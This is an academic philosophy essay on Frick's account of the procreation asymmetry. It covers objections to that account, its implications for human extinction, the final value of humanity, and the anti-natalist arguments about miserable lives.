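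Frick's best reply is to drop the talk of an ideal and rely on the Principle of Standard Selection alone. To apply it, we only need to know that 60 satisfies the well-being standard better than 20. But then the principle needs support from cases outside procreation, and Aaron thinks there aren't any.

In the most detailed such case in Frick's 2020 paper, you can hire either of two workers for the same pay, but one lives in a country where taxes are so high that she would keep only a small fraction of it. Either would receive adequate pay, and hiring either would do the same amount of good overall. Frick thinks you should hire the one who would keep more, although you have no reason to hire somebody just to pay them adequately. Aaron suspects that we are reacting to the excessive taxes, and says the intuition disappears if we imagine the government spending the money well.

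Aaron offers a cleaner case. You need a freelance graphic designer, and one candidate would receive $4,000 after tax and the other $5,000. Both amounts are clearly adequate. Each designer would buy the same computer, which costs the first $2,000 and the second $3,000 because of an import tax, and prices are otherwise the same. According to Aaron, people generally judge that it doesn't matter whom you hire. If the second designer is more adequately paid, this is a counterexample to Frick's principle.

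Frick can say that neither designer is more adequately paid, because what matters is what the pay is worth to them, and each ends up with a computer and $2,000. This reply saves the principle, but it doesn't supply the support Frick wanted. If we change the case so that one designer is better off, a utilitarian can explain our preference by the extra good we would do. If we keep the total good equal by letting the taxes help other people, we return to the hiring case, where the intuition is weak. Aaron thinks the same difficulty arises when we choose between promises that we could keep to different degrees.

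### Does the account explain the asymmetry?

The Threshold Requirement doesn't imply that we have a reason to create happy people. But as Bykvist and Campbell point out, it doesn't imply that we have no such reason either, and the second half of the asymmetry is that we have none. Frick can't establish this by making the Threshold Requirement our only reason concerning well-being in procreation, because he adds the other two requirements himself. He could claim that all such reasons come from standards, but a totalist would deny that, so he would have to return to the argument from moral status.

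Bykvist and Campbell think Frick leaves a further asymmetry unexplained here. He has to say that the misery Ada would suffer gives us a reason not to create her even if she never exists, or his view would be as unstable as actualism. But then, much as Chappell argues, he needs to explain why our reasons to give her a happy life must depend on her existence. Without an explanation, his appeal to standards begs the question.

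Another of their objections is less damaging. You make the Threshold Requirement's conditional true whether you create a happy child or have no child, so either way you do something you have a strong reason to do. Bykvist and Campbell call this a "delightful dilemma" and say that it misrepresents the intuition that we have no positive reason to create the happy child. They suggest making the reason contrastive, so that it is a reason to make the conditional true rather than false. If you can only have a happy child or none, you can't make it false, so the reason doesn't apply. This seems to solve the problem. Even without the change, a reason that you satisfy whatever you do can't favour one option over another.

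Chappell objects that Frick's account is offensive to the value of humanity. Frick's conditional reasons only give us outcomes to avoid, so creating a person, like making a promise, can make things worse but never better.

Frick can answer part of this, because his view is about reasons to create people and still gives us strong reasons to save and improve the lives of people who exist. Parents can love a child without thinking that they would have failed to respond to something valuable by not having one. But Chappell is right that, on Frick's view, even the best life imaginable counts for nothing in itself when we decide whether to create someone. Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, openly accepts something similar. He argues that we have moral reasons to prevent what is bad but none to promote what is good, and he favours the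 happier child by treating unfulfilled potential as a misfortune.

### An argument from three options

Campbell and Kaczmarek (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, argue against a whole family of theories that support the asymmetry. According to these theories, an option is permissible if it makes nobody worse off than they could have been and gives nobody a miserable life instead of no life. The argument sets aside choices between different possible children, so that it can also apply to views like Frick's. In their main case Ella exists whatever we do, and n is a very large number of people whom we could create:

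| Option | Ella | n other people |
|---|---|---|
| A | −9 | Never exist |
| B | 1 | 1 each |
| C | −10 | 1,000 each |

If only A and C are available, A harms nobody, so we are not required to choose C. Campbell and Kaczmarek then add B and apply four principles:

- Adding B can't make C required, because C is even worse for Ella than A.
- A is now wrong, because the only person in it is miserable and we could have had only happy people.
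- B is wrong if n and the happiness available in C are large enough, because it harms so many more people, and each so much more, than the alternatives do.
- At least one option is permissible.

If A and B are wrong and something is permissible, it must be C. But then C is required, which contradicts the principle about adding B.

The argument still applies to Frick, even though he writes about reasons that other reasons can outweigh and doesn't claim that every harmless act is permissible. Between A and C, he thinks we have a reason not to make Ella worse off and no reason to create the happy people, so he must agree that we needn't choose C. Campbell and Kaczmarek think that any principle with this implication faces the same conflict. Frick's requirements also seem to rank the options in a circle. Ella's well-being favours B over A, the Maximization Requirement favours C over B if enough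 people would gain, and Ella's well-being favours A over C.

Frick could stop the circle at B by giving Ella's interests absolute priority over those of people who needn't exist, provided those people's lives would be good. Campbell and Kaczmarek reply with a case in which Josie could live alone at 100, at 101 alongside new people at 1, or at 99 alongside the same new people at 99. Absolute priority for Josie would require us to choose 101 for her and 1 for everyone else. This is especially awkward for Frick, who thinks we have a weighty reason to raise X from 20 to 60. He already accepts that an extra option can affect how two others compare, so he might instead say that adding B makes C required. But then we would have to leave Ella at −10 when she could have had −9 or 1, and the only people who gained would be people he thinks we had no reason to create.

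## What the view implies about human extinction

If one happy life gives us no reason to create the person who would live it, a trillion happy lives seem to give us no reason either. Yet many people think it would be terrible for humanity to die out early when we could have prevented it. Frick calls the most common explanation of this the Argument from Additional Lives:

1. Additional happy lives make the world go better, all else equal.
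2. Additional miserable lives make the world go worse, all else equal.
3. If humanity survives for as long as possible, the goodness of the additional happy lives will outweigh the badness of the additional miserable ones.
4. So the world goes better if humanity survives for as long as possible.
5. We have moral reason to do what makes the world go better.
6. So we have moral reason to help humanity survive for as long as possible.

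Frick grants premise 3 for the sake of argument, since progress in medicine and agriculture could keep most lives worth living despite problems such as climate change. He rejects premise 1, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka openly accepted. Kavka imagined God choosing between a universe with one happy planet and a universe with two. He thought God should prefer two, and he compared later generations to the second planet.

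### From reasons to better outcomes

Premise 1 is about outcomes, whereas Frick argues for the asymmetry as a claim about reasons. The philosopher Michael Tooley accepts that we have no reason to create happy people but thinks they make the world better. Frick doubts that "better" would mean anything if it made no difference to what we have reason to do. He proposes the biconditional buck-passing view, on which one outcome in a given choice is better than another if and only if, and because, someone with full information would have more reason overall to bring it about. So if we have no reason to create a happy child rather than no child, the world with the child isn't better.

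Frick doesn't think the two worlds are exactly equal in value either. If they were, a small improvement to one would make it better than the other. But raising the child's well-being from 60 to 90 still gives us no reason to create the child, so he says the worlds are "on a par". Totalists could accept this link between reasons and betterness and use it to defend premise 1, so it doesn't give Frick a new argument against them.

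Broome objects that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", because it can swallow up losses that ought to count. Suppose Ann exists whatever we do, but Ben doesn't:

| Outcome | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | Never exists |
| A+ | 60 | 10 |
| B | 50 | 40 |

B is better than A+, because it has more total well-being and shares it more equally. If adding Ben is neutral, A+ is not worse than A. It seems to follow that B is not worse than A, even though Ann loses 10 and the only other difference is Ben's supposedly neutral existence. The problem is much bigger with extinction. The many neutral lives in a long future might cancel out the good of saving everyone alive today, and then we couldn't even say that a deadly extinction would make the world worse.

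On Frick's account, Ann's loss is still a reason to choose A over B, and Ben's happiness is no reason to choose B over A, so B is worse. Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox has the same structure, with billions of people in place of Ann and Ben. Frick solves it by saying that A+ is not worse than A when only those two are available, but is worse once B is also available, because we could then have reduced the inequality by making Ben better off. With all three available, A is best and A+ is worst.

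He supports this dependence on other options with a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Throwing a bystander, Peter, into its path would save them but paralyse him, and many think this would be wrong. Now suppose you could also permissibly divert the trolley so that it killed Peter instead, and that you would do so if you didn't throw him. Throwing him may then become permissible, because being paralysed is less bad for him than being killed.

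Frick also thinks the greediness objection counts as much against Broome's own view, on which there is a single but vague level of well-being at which a new life is neutral. If that level could be anywhere from 0 to 50, adding Ben at 40 could be worth anything from a gain of 40 to a loss of 10. It is then unsettled whether B is worse than A, despite Ann's loss. *On the survival of humanity* returns to Broome's objection. But even if Frick is right about Broome, this doesn't show that neutrality is harmless, and the answer about Ann's reason is a better reply to the objection.

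### What is bad about extinction on any view

Extinction could involve billions of early deaths and a great deal of suffering, which are bad whatever we think about possible people. But Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The main difference seems to be that if humanity survives, other people will outlive them.

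The philosopher Samuel Scheffler explains part of why humanity's survival matters to us. Much of what gives our lives meaning depends on people living after we die. Cancer research would lose much of its point if nobody were left to benefit from it, and a tradition can't succeed if nobody carries it on. Frick accepts this but thinks such concerns fade after a few generations, once the traditions and projects we care about have disappeared anyway, so they can't explain why we should look for asteroids that may not hit the Earth for thousands of years.

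Jonathan Glover's thought experiment removes even more of the usual reasons for objecting to extinction. Everyone alive could take a drug that makes them infertile but so happy that it more than makes up for having no successors. Glover thinks it would still be wrong to let humanity end this way. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, group Frick with Scanlon, who holds that whether a moral principle is justifiable depends only on individuals' reasons for objecting to it and its alternatives. People who never exist can't object, and the drug leaves everyone else better off, so it is hard to say who could complain.

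The philosopher James Lenman concludes that, impersonally speaking, it doesn't matter when humanity goes extinct. He accepts that it matters to us that we and our immediate descendants are not the last, but some generation has to be the last. He argues that if the value of human lives gave us reason to want more generations, it would give us just as much reason to want more people in each generation. Lenman doesn't think it matters how many white rhinos are alive at once, provided there are some, so he sees no reason to want more generations of them.

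Some philosophers, including Kavka and Tooley, reply that early extinction would be like a person dying young. Lenman answers that human history lacks the natural narrative shape of a life. Frick agrees, and adds that humanity has no interests or projects beyond those of its members, so it loses nothing by ending. Still, he thinks that if the asymmetry implied Lenman's conclusion, that would count seriously against it.

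### Humanity as something to preserve

Frick's alternative is the Argument from the Final Value of Humanity. Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake. Many people think that languages, cultures and species have such value, and we spend millions preserving rare plants and animals that have no identifiable scientific or aesthetic value to us. Frick thinks humanity has final value too, because of qualities such as its capacity for complex language, its sensitivity to moral reasons and its ability to create art. Valuing something for its own sake normally involves wanting it to survive. G. A. Cohen observed that you can't decide to cherish something only until something better comes along, though you can decide to value a useful thing that way. According to Frick, each generation therefore has a moral reason to help humanity survive.

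This is not a reason to have as many people as possible. Someone who values Aboriginal Australian culture wants it to go on having members, but needn't want it to have as many as possible. Lenman also objects that we don't regret the absence of jazz from the sixteenth century, so valuing something doesn't seem to require wanting it to exist for as much of history as possible. Frick agrees, and says we don't regret the absence of humans from the age of the dinosaurs. But wanting something to survive is different from wanting it to fill as much time as possible. For example, you may dread dying five years from now without minding that you weren't born five years earlier.

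The difference from totalism shows up if we compare three possible futures in which everyone is equally happy. Suppose generations are 25 years apart:

| Future | People who ever live | Duration | Totalism | Final value of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 generations of 1 billion | 1 trillion | 25,000 years | Joint second | Best |
| 10 generations of 100 billion | 1 trillion | 250 years | Joint second | Joint second |
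| 10 generations of 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 250 years | Best | Joint second |

Totalists are indifferent between the first two futures because each contains a trillion equally happy lives. Frick has reason to favour the first over the second, and would have the same reason to favour it over the third, although the third has ten times as many happy people. Favouring the first future over the second seems intuitive. Favouring it over the third is more contentious, but anyone who accepts the asymmetry already agrees that the extra nine trillion happy lives are no reason to choose the third.

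Frick's reply to Lenman explains why people living now, or in any later generation, should want humanity to continue, but not why a longer history would be better from a point of view outside time. Frick's remark about the dinosaurs suggests that he doesn't think it would be. If Lenman only means to deny that a longer history is better in this timeless sense, they disagree less than they seem to. But Frick has answered the practical question, because we always choose at some point in history, when humanity already exists.

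### What exactly should survive

Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, finds an ambiguity in Frick's claim that we can value humanity without wanting more instances of it. If "humanity" means all human beings collectively, there can be only one instance of it. If Frick means that we can value humans without wanting more of them, we could do so while letting the species die out. She compares humanity to a forest, which we can preserve without planting other forests but not without planting new trees.

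Frick can accept the comparison. He says we should care about the continued existence of humankind, which requires new people but not as many as possible. So we sometimes have a reason to create people, but the reason isn't their happiness, so it doesn't contradict the asymmetry. A couple in a world of eight billion would have little or no reason of this sort to have a child, whereas the last fertile couple on Earth might have a strong one.

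Frick thinks biological survival is not enough. He imagines humans who lay eggs and then vanish without trace before their children hatch. The species survives, but family relationships, traditions and any sense of history are lost. Finneron-Burns describes other cases in which humans continue without much of what we value about humanity, such as one where a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. She argues that if everyone led a wretched life, Frick should accept that extinction would not be bad, because humanity would either have already ended or have lost its value. Frick does allow that the reason to preserve humanity would be outweighed or silenced if future lives were not worth living.

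Finneron-Burns also asks whether humanity could survive without humans. If its capacities are what make it valuable, conscious machines or human minds uploaded to computers might have them too. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord would count at least some such successors as part of humanity. Derek Shiller argues that we should bring about our own extinction to make room for artificial beings whose lives would be better. Finneron-Burns prefers to define humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, partly because we feel kinship with our own species. The capacities Frick lists don't settle whether he should agree with her. But if we should cherish humanity in Cohen's sense, Frick can reply to Shiller that we don't cherish something if we are willing to replace it as soon as something better becomes available.

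### How strong is the reason?

Suppose a programme would reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million, and survival would mean a trillion additional happy lives. On totalism, the programme is worth as much as creating a million happy lives for certain. Frick can't do this calculation. He calls our reasons to prevent extinction weighty but doesn't say how to compare them with, for example, our reasons to save a million existing people.

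Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, uses this lack of a measure to object to any view on which humanity's survival has value beyond the well-being of future people. If all future lives would be barely worth living, such views imply that survival is better than extinction. If all would be barely not worth living, extinction is presumably better. The first future can be turned into the second by making one life at a time slightly worse. If extinction becomes better as soon as total well-being is negative, humanity's additional value makes no more difference than whether one person's life is just above or just below zero. If extinction becomes better only at some later point, Fanciullo sees no principled way to identify that point. He adds that calling survival and extinction imprecisely equal for part of the range only raises the question of where that part ends.

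Fanciullo admits that this doesn't show that such views are false. Most people who accept several values can't say exactly how much of one makes up for a loss of another, and we still think promises bind us even though nobody can say how much inconvenience justifies breaking one. The simple sum Fanciullo prefers also depends on counting happy lives as a reason for survival, and Frick denies that they are one. But this denial also makes weighing harder for Frick, because in a future with both happy and miserable people, he has to weigh humanity's value against the misery without counting the happiness in favour of survival.

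### Do miserable lives count in favour of extinction?

Anti-natalists hold that, other things being equal, it is wrong to have children. One argument for this is that every life contains some bad things, and if those count against creating a person while the good things count for nothing, we should never create anyone. Frick replies that the good things in a life can cancel the bad ones without being a reason to create that life. Similarly, a professional tennis player would be embarrassed to lose to an amateur and would win no glory by beating one. The professional will certainly lose some points, but this is no reason not to play if they will win the match.

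McMahan has called it "strikingly ad hoc" to claim that the good things in a life can cancel the bad ones but give us no reason to create that life. Frick answers that this follows from his account of the asymmetry, so his reply is only as strong as that account. If the reply works, the ordinary pains in happy people's lives don't count in favour of extinction.

Frick also answers an argument from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who thinks it is morally problematic to harm people without their consent merely to give them benefits. She imagines a rich man who drops gold on an island and breaks somebody's arm. Frick points out that the islanders could in principle have been asked for their consent, whereas nobody can be asked before they exist. He also thinks creating a child usually only exposes the child to later harms, much as sending a child to school does.

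A good life can't cancel someone else's misery in this way. Suppose one in every 1,000 people in the longest future above would have a miserable life. That makes a billion miserable people, and on Frick's view the other 999 billion people's happiness is no reason to create them. If each generation had 100 billion people instead, 100 billion people would be miserable, but humanity's survival would be no more valuable than before. Unless that value always takes priority over misery, there must be some population large enough for extinction to be better, even though 99.9% of people would be happy.

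Frick argues that individual parents can be justified in taking a small risk of having a miserable child, because many people feel that their lives would lack something important without children. Sometimes the same child could have been born without the condition that makes its life miserable, so having the child was a gamble likely to benefit it. The risk is harder to justify when the condition is genetic and that particular child couldn't have existed without it. Frick imagines 999 sperm that would produce happy children for every one that would produce a miserable child. The parents can't tell the miserable child that it had a good chance of being happy, because any happy child would have been a different child.

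Frick replies that we also allow some activities that can harm certain existing people but can't benefit them, provided we take enough care. He thinks we should judge a risk before we know how it turns out, which means discounting each person's objection by how unlikely that person is to suffer. The small chance that a particular child will exist and be miserable then weighs less than the certain burden on would-be parents if nobody may have children.

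But any particular possible child is extremely unlikely to exist. This would be true even if 999 in every 1,000 possible children would be miserable, and having children would then clearly be wrong. Frick should instead use the chance that whichever child the parents have will be miserable, which is one in 1,000 in his example. His conclusion about ordinary parents could still hold after this change, since the risk is small and their interest in having children is strong.

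This defence extends to the species in one respect. If each couple may take the risk, many couples taking it doesn't by itself make any of them act wrongly, even though some children will almost certainly be miserable. But the defence relies on the parents' interest in having children, and in Glover's case the drug more than compensates them for not having any. Humanity's final value is then the only reason Frick has offered for refusing the drug, and it would have to outweigh the misery of a billion people.
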